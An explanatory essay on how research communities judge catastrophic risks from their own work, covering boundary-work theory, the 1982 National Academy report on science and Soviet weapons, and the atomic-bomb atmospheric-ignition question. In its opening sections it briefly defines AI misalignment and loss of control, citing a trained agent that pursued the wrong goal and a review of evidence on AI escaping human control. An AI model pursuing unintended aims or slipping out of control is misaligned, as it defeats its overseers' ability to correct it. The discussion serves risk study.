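# How research communities assess catastrophic risks arising from their own work

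## What does it mean for a research community to assess its own risks?

Some research carries a chance of disaster that nobody can measure in advance. Physicists have asked whether colliding atomic nuclei could start a reaction that consumes the Earth, biologists whether an altered microbe could escape the laboratory and spread, and AI researchers whether a very capable system could slip out of human control. *Uncertain Risks* (2022), a law review article on such scenarios, quotes the legal scholar Barry Furrow, who in 1983 put the risks of research in a separate category because uncertainty is their "dominant feature". Somebody still has to judge these risks before the work goes ahead, and the people best able to do so are usually the researchers themselves. They know which parts of a risk assessment are well supported and which are weak, but their careers, grants and years of preparation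 also depend on what it concludes.

Companies that do research are in the same position. On 5 December 2026, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had told the US government, and that they would publish neither their methods nor an exact timeline. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but it leaves ordinary readers unable to check the risk assessment made by the companies that found the weaknesses.

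### The terms

A research community consists of the people who do a kind of research and the societies, laboratories and panels that speak for them. Some of these are professional bodies, which set a field's standards, award its qualifications, and can speak for their members without consulting them. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) also includes governments and funders. The narrower definition is more useful for judging self-assessments, because governments and funders often have to decide whether to believe them. A self-assessment is a judgement of a field's dangers by people who work in the field or draw their pay from it, while an outside assessor does not work in the field or draw pay from it.

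Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of millions of deaths or more, up to human extinction. Many writers speak instead of existential risk, which is harder to define. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, point out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition covers any permanent failure to reach technological maturity. By that definition, a humanity that lived sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would count as an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. A count of deaths is cruder, but people with different ideas of a good future can agree on it.

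An AI system is misaligned when it pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent trained to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Loss of control occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) notes that sufficient safety measures might prevent misalignment from leading to loss of control.

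The word "control" has no settled definition. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) found that writers on the subject often leave it undefined, and proposed defining it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the potential for losing control to AI has existed for a long time. Two researchers who agree on every fact could therefore give opposite answers to the same survey question if one uses this definition and the other is thinking of a machine takeover.

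### Four forms of self-assessment

Communities put their self-assessments before the public mainly as commissioned safety reports, conferences, signed statements and surveys.

A commissioned report sets out its argument step by step, so a rival expert can look for the step that fails. But whoever commissions the report also picks the panel and frames the question. *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (Kapusta, 2008) recounts how the director of Brookhaven National Laboratory appointed the physicists who cleared its collider, and how the American judge Richard Posner objected that they had strong motives for wanting the experiments to go ahead. Kapusta, himself a physicist, replied that physicists enjoy challenging one another's calculations.

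The sponsors of the *International AI Safety Report* did a lot to address this kind of complaint. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, the writers had full discretion over the text, and reviewers came from civil society as well as from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The drawback of such a broad process is that the report is not any particular party's assessment. Bengio and colleagues state in a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. They also report that experts disagree about loss of control. Some consider it implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention given how bad it could be.

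A research community can use a conference to agree on rules for its own conduct. At Asilomar in California in 1975, molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for recombining DNA from different organisms and recommended deferring some experiments. This showed observers that they took the hazard seriously enough to give something up. The agreement does not show how they viewed the questions that the organisers left out. Sundaram records that the agenda omitted biological warfare and gene therapy, and that some 150 molecular biologists attended, with a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist. Sundaram also asks whether the scientists were trying to head off stricter rules from outside, but does not settle the question.

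Signatures show that named people will publicly support a statement, but not what share of researchers agree with it. If a thousand researchers sign a letter, ten thousand others may have refused, never seen it, or objected to one clause. The text also has to be loose enough for everyone to sign, so two signatories may hold different views of the danger. Signatories can also be organisations. The cryptography statement, for example, gives the position that two companies settled on while consulting a government, but not what their individual researchers think.

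Surveys can include people who would never sign a public statement, and they record a range of opinions instead of a single position. They are also subject to selection effects, since people who answer may differ from people who ignore the invitation. Results can depend on wording too. Cremer and Kemp mention a study of attitudes to human extinction in which the overlap between lay and expert views depended heavily on how the questions were framed. Surveys also usually collect numbers without reasons, so if a respondent puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%, nobody can check the reasoning for errors.

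### What "understate" can mean when nothing has happened

A risk is best called understated if the estimate was lower than the evidence available at the time supported, and overstated if it was higher. The outcome alone is a poor test. If a field puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million when the true chance is one in a thousand, no disaster will happen in 999 cases out of 1,000, and the estimate will appear to have been right.

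A very small figure can fail this test even when its authors were careful. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observed that a report which puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives that chance on the condition that its own argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

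A report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, using an argument that has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed. Even if the argument is flawed, the catastrophe may have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The chance of a flaw still adds a risk of one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all the risk then comes from argument failure, the possibility that the reasoning behind the estimate is mistaken.

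One in a thousand is not too high a guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones get, and retractions only cover flaws that colleagues notice. They concede that the hard sciences may do better. The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is generally even harder to estimate. Correcting for possible flaws barely changes an estimate of 10% and lowers an estimate of near-certain catastrophe. The correction therefore matters more for colliders than for AI, where, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, people claim probabilities of disaster that are very far from tiny.

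Some statements about risk set an upper limit or grade the evidence rather than estimate how likely a disaster is. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) stressed that when physicists infer safety from the fact that natural events have not already produced the disaster, they obtain only an upper limit on the risk. The true risk may be anywhere below that limit, including zero. Treating the limit as the risk itself overstates the danger, and calling the work safe when the limit is uncomfortably high understates it. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of AI systems and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". That phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, and they warn against reading it as "unlikely".

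### Four yardsticks

The most direct way to check a self-assessment is to compare it with the rate of accidents that followed, but this requires many trials. With 95% confidence, n trials without an accident rule out only risks above roughly 3/n per trial, so 300 flights without an accident are compatible with a true risk of nearly one in a hundred per flight. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that even for the space shuttle *Challenger*, engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. Counting accidents is useless for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Accident counts also mislead when people heed a warning, because their precautions lower the accident rate that would have shown the warning was right.

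Later scientific knowledge can settle whether a feared mechanism was real even if it never hurt anyone. *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review in Resources of a book by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, reports that Mazur examined 31 public controversies over health risks from 1948 to 1971 and found 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not. He used old cases because deeper knowledge had changed the verdict on many of them since 1977, and those verdicts may change again. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that earlier writers had called false alarms over health and the environment. About a third proved to be real risks, and in another third the science was still open. Only four met the strict test for a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted and that scientists were highly confident the suspected risk did not exist. The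 supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer did not qualify, because nobody had regulated coffee. Judging by hindsight is also unfair to reasonable caution, because a researcher who gave a 5% chance to a mechanism that later proved impossible did not necessarily overstate the risk.

An outside assessor can work from the same data as the insiders, without waiting for hindsight. Kent did this with the collider reports, and one group withdrew its reassuring description of its own numbers after he objected. But he disagreed largely about how much risk is tolerable, so insiders and outsiders may reach different conclusions because their values differ, even when they agree on the physics. Outsiders also depend on funders, and people paid to study catastrophe have their own reasons to find it. Cremer and Kemp counted $196 million in grants that a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had made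 for work on potential risks from AI up to December 2021. The "weakly plausible" review has a lead author at the Future of Life Institute, which runs a grant programme on AI safety. Its modest verdict therefore comes close to a statement against interest, a claim that would hurt its speaker's interests if people believed it, although the review also calls for sustained investment in evaluating AI systems.

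The remaining yardstick is the gap between what members of a community tell each other and what they tell everyone else. A wide gap would be strong evidence that they shade their public statements, because the same people hold the same data in both settings. The blogger akkartik (2008) argued that only a secret report can be frank nowadays, since merely asking the question in public threatens a field's funding. His only evidence was a comparison of two reports, and an episode at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory fits the idea poorly, because secrecy there brought no visible gain in rigour. In the 1970s physicists at the laboratory wondered whether their accelerator, the Bevalac, might create a super-dense form of nuclear matter that would swallow everything around it. A committee of seven, including the laboratory's own associate director for nuclear science, met behind closed doors in January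 1978 and agreed unanimously after a day and a half that this would not happen. Its written report, dated May 1979, fills one page. Kapusta calls the report astonishingly brief and says that it never circulated widely and that the laboratory director's office had no official record of it when he asked.

Informal remarks can be more reassuring than published ones. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists had published no probability for a black-hole disaster at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, although one of them mentioned a figure below 10<sup>-40</sup> at a conference. Private talk is also an incomplete and unreliable source, because it survives by luck and people joke and boast in it.

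### Error, bias and the choice of cases

An estimate that one of these yardsticks shows to be too low is not necessarily biased, since honest mistakes are common. Ord and colleagues cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and transcription. By their arithmetic, a one-in-a-billion estimate can be far too low even if its author has no stake in the answer. Bias is more likely when mistakes favour the convenient answer more often than chance would explain, or when authors check unwelcome results more carefully than welcome ones. It does not require dishonesty. If people who think a line of research is dangerous stay out of it, those who remain will sincerely give low estimates.

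One panel's estimate may be biased for a local reason, such as a forceful chairman or a deadline. If assessments across fields tended to be biased in the same way, the cause would have to be something physicists, biologists and engineers share. One candidate is the wish to protect their autonomy, which figures in what the sociologist Thomas Gieryn called boundary-work, the ways scientists describe science to the public to their own advantage. To show that such a tendency exists, researchers would need to examine many assessments, chosen without regard to their conclusions.

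Nobody chose the well-known cases that way. Mazur's 31 came from an earlier researcher's list of public controversies. The European Environment Agency's first volume of case studies on early warnings contained only warnings that people had wrongly ignored; its editors invited industry representatives to submit false alarms but received no suitable examples. Hansen and Tickner did search for false alarms, but most of their 88 cases came from a handful of publications. The proportions 18 in 31 and four in 88 therefore depend at least as much on how the lists were compiled as on how often alarms are false. Both lists also consist only of alarms, so they leave out correct assurances of safety that nobody disputed. AI research has a similar problem. Uuk and colleagues concede that their 19 studies probably include too many with striking positive findings, because null results attract less attention.

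The Bevalac review nearly stayed unknown. *Physics Today* mentioned it in 1993 because Kapusta, whom the editor had asked to review an article on the accelerator, suggested adding a paragraph about it. The FBI later put the article's two authors on a watch list as possible targets of the Unabomber, who was mailing bombs. Nobody has counted how many similar reviews, sound or unsound, remain unpublished. Without that count, a few famous disputes can show how a community goes wrong but not how often this happens.

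## What does boundary-work theory predict about such assessments?

Physicists, biologists and engineers all need public money and public permission. If that need distorts what they tell the public about danger, their errors should follow a pattern, and Gieryn's theory of boundary-work suggests what it would be. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) begins with philosophers' failure to settle what separates science from everything else. Gieryn noticed that other people draw this line every day. Schools teach chemistry but not alchemy, and journal editors reject papers as unscientific. Scientists care a good deal about where the line is drawn, because money, jobs and authority go to those who count as scientists.

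In boundary-work, scientists addressing the public or politicians use certain features of science, such as its methods or values, to set it apart from a less impressive neighbouring activity. Gieryn did not study estimates of catastrophic risk, so applying his theory to them is an extrapolation.

### Strains and interests

Sociologists already had two explanations of why professions describe themselves as they do. According to interest theories, which go back to Karl Marx and Karl Mannheim, professions use ideas about themselves to compete for money and power. According to strain theories, which go back to Talcott Parsons, these ideas help their members cope with contradictory demands. For instance, a business leader whose job conflicts with society's wider values will adopt ideas that smooth over the conflict.

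Gieryn used both strains and interests to explain how scientists describe science. Scientists face many contradictory demands. They should strive to be first with a discovery, yet be too modest to fight over the credit. Their work is both practical and pure, and in principle anyone can check it, though in practice only experts can. Because of these strains, science can be truthfully described in several ways, and scientists' interests guide which description they use on a given occasion.

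For this reason he denies that the scientists he studied acted in "bad faith". A scientist who calls research useful in one speech and pure in the next is not lying, because the research is both. He argues that self-interest alone could explain such speeches only if the profession were cynical and the public very gullible. Explaining them by strain alone, he adds, would ignore that scientists also compete for power and resources. If he is right, a community can give a misleading picture of a danger without making any false statements. Checking each sentence for accuracy will not reveal this, so a reader also has to ask what the researchers left out.

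### Expansion, monopoly and autonomy

Scientists are especially likely to do boundary-work, on this account, when they want to expand their authority, monopolise it or protect their autonomy.

John Tyndall, a physicist who lectured at the Royal Institution in London in the later nineteenth century, is the example of expansion. He wanted more public support for science. The Church had power over education and kept science out of some of it. Engineers were a different obstacle, because steam engines and telegraphs made it seem that Britain could progress without scientists. Tyndall described science as useful and empirical when he contrasted it with religion, but as theoretical and pure when he contrasted it with engineering, a search for unseen causes by people who did not care about profit. Calling science pure also helped the case for government grants, because the prime minister, William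 Gladstone, often said that industrialists who paid for useful research would get their money back in profits, which left the government no reason to pay for it.

Anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh wanted a monopoly that excluded phrenologists, who claimed to read a person's character from the bumps on the skull. The philosopher William Hamilton challenged the leading phrenologist, George Combe, to name one practical anatomist who would stake his reputation on phrenology. Combe replied that most experts had already expressed contempt for it and so could not judge it fairly, and he urged his audiences to check the skulls for themselves. The university denied Combe its chair of logic, and he could not form a phrenological section in the British Association for the Advancement of Science. The same quarrel can arise over a field's risks, when insiders object that their critics lack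 training and the critics reply that the insiders have already made up their minds.

Once scientists have won public money, they want autonomy in how they use it. Calls for regulation often come when research disappoints the public or produces something people fear. Scientists can then distinguish those who produce knowledge from those who use it, and blame the users for any harm. This kind of boundary-work bears most directly on catastrophic risk. Gieryn's example of it was a year old when he published.

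### The 1982 report on science and Soviet weapons

In the early 1980s, officials in the Reagan administration feared that the Soviet Union was using American research to build weapons. In August 1982 the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optics conference in San Diego, saying that some had potential military uses and that Soviet scientists would attend. A month later, a 19-member panel led by the physicist Dale Corson published the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

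Gieryn divides the panel's case into four arguments:

1. University research is distinct from industrial production. It aims at knowledge for its own sake, and what scientists publish is theory and data, not recipes for making hardware.
2. Such research has given the Soviet military very little. The damaging losses came from legal purchases of equipment, espionage, and illegal dealing by individuals and companies.
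3. Controls would do harm. Scientists would avoid militarily sensitive fields, Americans would lose contact with Soviet work in areas where it was strong, such as plasma physics, and errors would escape criticism.
4. Well-funded science protects the country better than secrecy does. The panel added that federal funding for universities had levelled off about 15 years earlier.

The first two arguments present university research as remote from weapons, while the last two present it as a foundation of American military strength. Gieryn accepts that both can be true, since basic knowledge can turn into products over time. But he argues that the panel drew a clear line between basic and applied science when it opposed controls and blurred that line when it sought support.

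The report supports this only in part. Gieryn quotes the National Academy of Sciences panel as recommending no restrictions on "any area of university research" but leaves out the rest of the sentence. There the panel included applied research and made an exception for technologies that met four conditions: they were developing fast, had direct military applications or involved production techniques with both civilian and military uses, would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term benefit, and were not available from a friendly country with weaker controls. So the panel was defending nearly all university research, including applied work, and accepting restrictions on a small part of it.

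Gieryn also credits the panel with a remark that the distinction between basic and applied research was becoming less relevant. The remark comes from *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*, a background paper by a staff consultant, Wallerstein. He was describing the mid-1970s, and he listed the change among "disturbing new trends" that had raised fears of leaks, not as part of a case for funding.

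The National Academy of Sciences panel also made some awkward admissions. It wrote that research into manufacturing know-how, the kind most useful to a rival's arms industry, was becoming more common on campuses, partly because universities had sought industrial money. It warned that Soviet agents might come to see campuses as a better target. In the few sensitive areas where secrecy was unwarranted, it was willing to give the government 60 days to request changes to a manuscript. Corson acknowledged in *What price security?* that openness was risky because new findings would inevitably reach adversaries. The panel accepted the risk because it thought American industry and the military could develop technology fast enough to stay ahead.

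The same chapter does contain the contrast Gieryn noticed. It describes open research both as no material danger in the near term and as a basis of the country's technological leadership. But a panel concerned only with protecting its own community would probably not have volunteered what this one did about universities and industrial money.

### Who decides, and what the public sees

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, applied the idea of boundary-work to the committees that advise regulators in her book *The Fifth Branch* (1990). Such committees usually claim to supply facts and leave policy to officials. Jasanoff argued that nobody can fix this division in advance, and that advisers and agencies negotiate it. If someone succeeds in labelling a question "scientific", scientists get to decide it.

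This move is easy to make when judging catastrophic risk, because the question "is it safe?" combines how likely a disaster is with how much risk people should tolerate. Physicists have special knowledge only of the likelihood. When Corson's panel declared the risk of openness acceptable, it relied partly on intelligence about leaks and partly on its members' views of what the country ought to accept. Harold Shapiro, a panel member and the president of the University of Michigan, agreed with the recommendations but added a comment to the National Academy of Sciences report. He noted that the panel had taken current American defence policy as given, and that other starting points were possible.

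In *Science on Stage* (2000), Stephen Hilgartner studied National Academy reports on diet and health and compared an advisory panel to a theatre company. The public sees a finished report in a single voice, while the drafts, disagreements and reviewers' objections stay backstage. This control over what outsiders see helps make the advice credible. It can also fail, and one of the reports he studied never came out in its original form because the Academy's reviewers and the committee could not agree.

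The 1982 panel also did some of its work backstage. Corson described its conclusions as unanimous, which leaves open how much the members disagreed before reaching them. Six members attended highly classified briefings and wrote a secret report, which the National Academy of Sciences offered only to readers with the right clearance. The secrecy had obvious security reasons, and the panel also published an unclassified version, but most readers had to take the evidence about leaks on trust. They could at least see who had examined it. The members included a former director of the National Security Agency, a former head of research at the Pentagon and several university presidents. The Department of Defense was one of the sponsors.

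Confidence also varies within a community. In *The Certainty Trough* (1998), Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argued that the people with the fewest doubts about a technology are those who are committed to it but only use the knowledge about it, such as programme managers. People who produce that knowledge have some doubts, because they know where it is weak. The most doubtful are those who feel alienated from the technology or back a rival one. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the committed users are in the trough. MacKenzie called it an oversimplification to expect that those nearest to a technology will be the most confident and those who know nothing about it will be afraid.

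His curve is a schematic summary of several pieces of research, so it ranks groups by how certain they are but doesn't measure the differences between them. It suggests that it matters who speaks for a field, because a laboratory director or a minister who relies on a safety calculation may be surer of it than the person who did it. It also complicates the view that self-interested scientists talk themselves into confidence. The curve describes what people believe, while boundary-work describes what they tell outsiders, so a researcher may have real doubts in the laboratory and still sound certain at a public hearing.

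### Predictions that could fail

Applied to assessments of danger, boundary-work theory yields at least four predictions. Each is paired here with a result that would count against it.

| Situation | What researchers should do if the theory is right | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are considering new controls | Play down the danger | Their estimates do not change when controls are proposed or dropped |
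| Researchers want money or facilities | Play up the power and importance of the same work | They describe its power in the same terms to funders and regulators |
| Harm has happened or looks likely | Blame users, companies or governments | They name their own experiments or publications as a cause |
| An outsider publishes a higher estimate of the risk | Question the outsider's qualifications | They answer the outsider's argument as they would a colleague's |

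The best evidence would come from the same people describing the same work to different audiences at about the same time. The changing public descriptions of certain influenza experiments come fairly close to this. When two descriptions are months apart, the researchers may simply have learned something new.

The 1982 report fits the first three predictions quite well, but it cannot serve as a test of them because Gieryn used it to build the theory. It fits the fourth poorly, because the panel did not dismiss its opponents as unqualified. The National Academy of Sciences lists officials from the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the Pentagon among the panel's briefers.

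A more serious difficulty is that the theory can explain warnings as easily as reassurances. Researchers who call their work safe may be protecting their autonomy. Those who call it dangerous may want grants for safety research, or may want to persuade governments that only they are competent to supervise the work. AI researchers' warnings can be attributed to either of these last two motives.

Cryptography provides an early example. In the late 1970s the National Security Agency worried that academic papers on encryption might break the law on arms exports. After several years of argument, researchers began voluntarily sending the agency their papers for comment before publication. By Corson's account, they had submitted some 50, and the agency had suggested changes to a couple. The cryptographers may have taken the danger seriously enough to give up some freedom, or they may have made a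 small concession to avoid compulsory controls. Boundary-work theory is consistent with either explanation, so the episode does not support it.

The theory is testable only if the person applying it specifies beforehand which interest is at stake and which description would serve it. It would be weakened if research communities regularly asked for controls that reduced their money, freedom and authority all at once, such as an outside licensing body that could stop their work and on which they had no seats. One such request might come from unusually conscientious scientists, but regular requests across several fields would be hard to reconcile with the idea that interests guide what scientists tell the public. Another test would compare the risk estimates of researchers who still depend on a field with those of equally knowledgeable people who have retired or left it. If both groups gave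 the same estimates, current interests would not explain them, although shared training still might.

Gieryn did not run tests of this kind. His three cases illustrate boundary-work, but he did not count the times scientists under pressure refrained from it. He notes that boundary-work sometimes fails to persuade, but those are still cases in which it occurred. In his later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science* (1998), he covers more disputes, including those over cold fusion and organic farming, and concludes that no stable criteria separate science from non-science.

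### Why a motive does not make a claim false

The Edinburgh anatomists had reputations and careers to protect, but they were also right about phrenology. Combe maintained that the cerebellum controlled sexual activity and was larger in men than in women. Hamilton's experiments suggested otherwise, and their value did not depend on what he stood to gain from Combe's defeat. Similarly, Gieryn says that the 1982 recommendations served scientists' professional interests, but he leaves it to the public and its legislators to decide whether they also served national security.

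The government's response lends the panel some support. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) repeated the finding that universities and open science had contributed little to Soviet gains. It left fundamental research unrestricted unless the government classified it, and it defined "fundamental" to include applied work. The administration had pressed for tighter controls and had its own intelligence on leaks, so its agreement carries some weight, but it is not independent confirmation because the directive cites the panel's study for the finding. Scientists had also "fought hard for this policy", according to Physics Today's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*. The dispute was still going in October 1985, when The Harvard Crimson's *Research Battle Leads to Policy Flip* (1985) described a new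 Pentagon report about open research at Harvard, other universities and private companies as the latest in a series of mutual accusations. The Pentagon's own interests do not make its complaints false either.

What a motive does change is how far a statement should move the listener. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a line of research is dangerous. Suppose also that the researchers would call it safe 95% of the time if it were safe, and 80% of the time if it were dangerous, and would otherwise issue a warning. These figures are invented, but the arithmetic holds generally. After a reassurance, the chance of danger is

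(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 8.6%

The reassurance lowers the estimated chance of danger only slightly. A warning from the same researchers would raise it to about 31%, because they would seldom warn about safe work. This is why people trust statements against interest. A warning is weaker evidence if researchers also gain from giving it. If grants for safety research led these researchers to warn about safe work 15% of the time, a warning would raise the chance of danger only to about 13%.

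In both cases the listener learns little from the verdict and has to examine the reasons for it. Boundary-work theory doesn't help with that, because it explains how scientists gain authority but not when they deserve it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans wanted sociologists to study that too, and to ask what scientists' knowledge and experience are worth compared with other people's. A critic who shows that physicists were afraid of losing their collider has a good reason to check their calculation, but still has to find a mistake in it to show that it is wrong.

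## How well founded were physicists' assurances about atomic bombs and colliders?

Critics found mistakes in the published safety case for one collider, and its authors withdrew part of it. The older argument that an atomic bomb could not ignite the atmosphere has held up under every later check, although the physicists who wrote it down in 1946 thought it needed more work.

### Teller's question

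In the summer of 1942 a handful of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked what the explosion would do to the air, which is mostly nitrogen. At very high temperatures, two nitrogen nuclei can collide hard enough to fuse and release energy. That energy might heat the surrounding air until more nuclei fused, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the idea seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton.

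Hans Bethe, later the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated how easily the nuclei could fuse. *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (Horgan, 2015) includes a 1991 interview in which Bethe recalled finding it "just incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Compton remembered the question as less settled. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), he wrote in his memoirs that he and Oppenheimer had decided they needed further experiments to confirm that the reaction would not run away. By the first bomb test, code-named Trinity, in July 1945, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

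Bethe told Horgan that he never thought about ignition at the test and was worried instead about the initiator, a part of the bomb he had helped design. Enrico Fermi took joking bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. James Conant, a chemist and one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash that lasted much longer than he expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

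### The energy balance

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946, a year after the Trinity test. Konopinski and Teller had apparently written an earlier paper in 1943, and much of the reasoning may therefore predate the test, though it is unclear how much.

A fire in the air would spread only if each newly heated region gained energy faster than it lost it. The region would gain energy when pairs of nitrogen nuclei fused and broke up again, because the fragments can carry off up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) and heat the nuclei they hit. It would lose energy when hot nuclei passed some of theirs to electrons, which give off X-rays as they swerve past other charged particles. Air is transparent to those X-rays, so their energy escapes without heating the air nearby. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs"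 calls the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor", and the fire goes out if this ratio stays above 1.

Without measurements of the reaction, "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) deliberately overestimated the danger wherever it was uncertain. It assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they met with enough energy, and that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains from fusion at every temperature, by a factor of thousands at the lower end. But this safety factor shrank as the temperature rose, falling to about 1.6 at 10 MeV, or roughly a hundred billion degrees.

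The margin of 1.6 is not alarming, because a bomb could not produce such heat. Wiescher and Langanke put the temperature of the air around a nuclear explosion at only a few million degrees. A bomb would also have to heat a large volume of air to keep the reaction going, because the fragments travel some distance before they give up their energy. The calculation in the 1946 report used a sphere of air 57 metres in radius. Heating it to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, even if all the energy went into heating that air. In practice, about 99% of the energy would go elsewhere. The Trinity bomb fell short by a factor of roughly 100 million.

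The report's abstract ends by calling a chain reaction in air impossible, and it leaves out the caveats that close the main text. As Kent points out, the authors conceded a remote chance that the air might burn in some more complicated way than they had analysed, in which case their conclusions might not apply. They added that further work was highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. They also warned that a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might still contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe.

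In October 1945, Teller privately told Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because before Trinity the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. The comparison helped his case for building the hydrogen bomb, but he was also admitting that the first test had gone ahead on weaker evidence.

### Bridgman's letter

In March 1946 the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe, worried that an underwater explosion planned for upcoming tests might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman was an expert on high pressures and admitted that he knew little nuclear physics. But he thought that, to an outsider, the case for running even the slightest risk of such a disaster looked "exceedingly weak".

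Bridgman feared a public backlash more than the destruction of the Earth. He wrote that if the public later learned that scientists had gone ahead on flimsy evidence, the reaction might end in the "suppression of all scientific freedom". Gieryn's theory of boundary-work suggests that scientists who want to protect their autonomy will play down a danger. Bridgman wanted to protect that autonomy too, but he concluded that his colleagues needed a better argument. However, he wrote this in a private letter, so he conceded nothing in public.

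Los Alamos forwarded Bridgman's letter to General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project. There is no sign that it changed the tests. The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller followed five months later and considered clouds of steam rising from the oceans, so it may have been partly an answer to Bridgman.

### What later measurements showed

In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. Alexander Zucker, one of the young scientists who made the measurements, said that for security reasons nobody told them directly what the measurements were for. According to Wiescher and Langanke, the fear of ignition lasted throughout the weapons tests because each increase in bomb size reduced the estimated safety margin. The measurements showed that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than the 1946 authors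 had assumed, so their guess had been cautious.

The question came back in 1975, when H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist, warned of an "ultimate catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and asked for a new calculation on a modern computer. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* quotes Bethe's reply that the claim was "nonsense". Dudley seems to have got his calculation in 1979, when Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a runaway nuclear reaction. Igniting the oceans would take 20 times as much deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons. The largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50 megatons.

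Bethe's public statements became more certain over these years. Time reported that soon after the war he told the Senate's Atomic Energy Committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", which is a fair summary of what the secret report would support. He later called it "simply impossible", after the measurements had removed the main reason for hedging.

### Compton's three in a million

No known calculation supports the best-known figure, three in a million. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported in *The American Weekly* that Compton had decided before the test not to go ahead if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than this, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. The 1946 report gives no probability, and Kent found nothing in it from which anyone could derive one.

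Bethe explained the figure in two ways. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In April 2000 he told Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, since he never corrected an article that made him look as if he had gambled with the future of humanity. Nautilus is more sceptical, because many of the remarks Buck attributed to Compton repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises the question of how much of an interview took place. Retelling has also garbled the number, which Horgan gives as one in three million, about nine times lower.

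If Bethe was right about the physics, Compton, a senior scientist, overstated the danger of his own project. His reported limit of three in a million is better evidence of the risk he would tolerate than of the actual risk. If he did set that limit, he would have accepted nearly that chance of ending human life to have the bomb before Nazi Germany. Researchers have since named a proposed measure of AI risk, the "Compton constant", after him.

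### Castle Bravo

The American weapons laboratories got another prediction badly wrong when they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Ord and colleagues report that the designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers understood the relevant physics, but they left the contribution of lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel, out of their model, and it supplied most of the energy.

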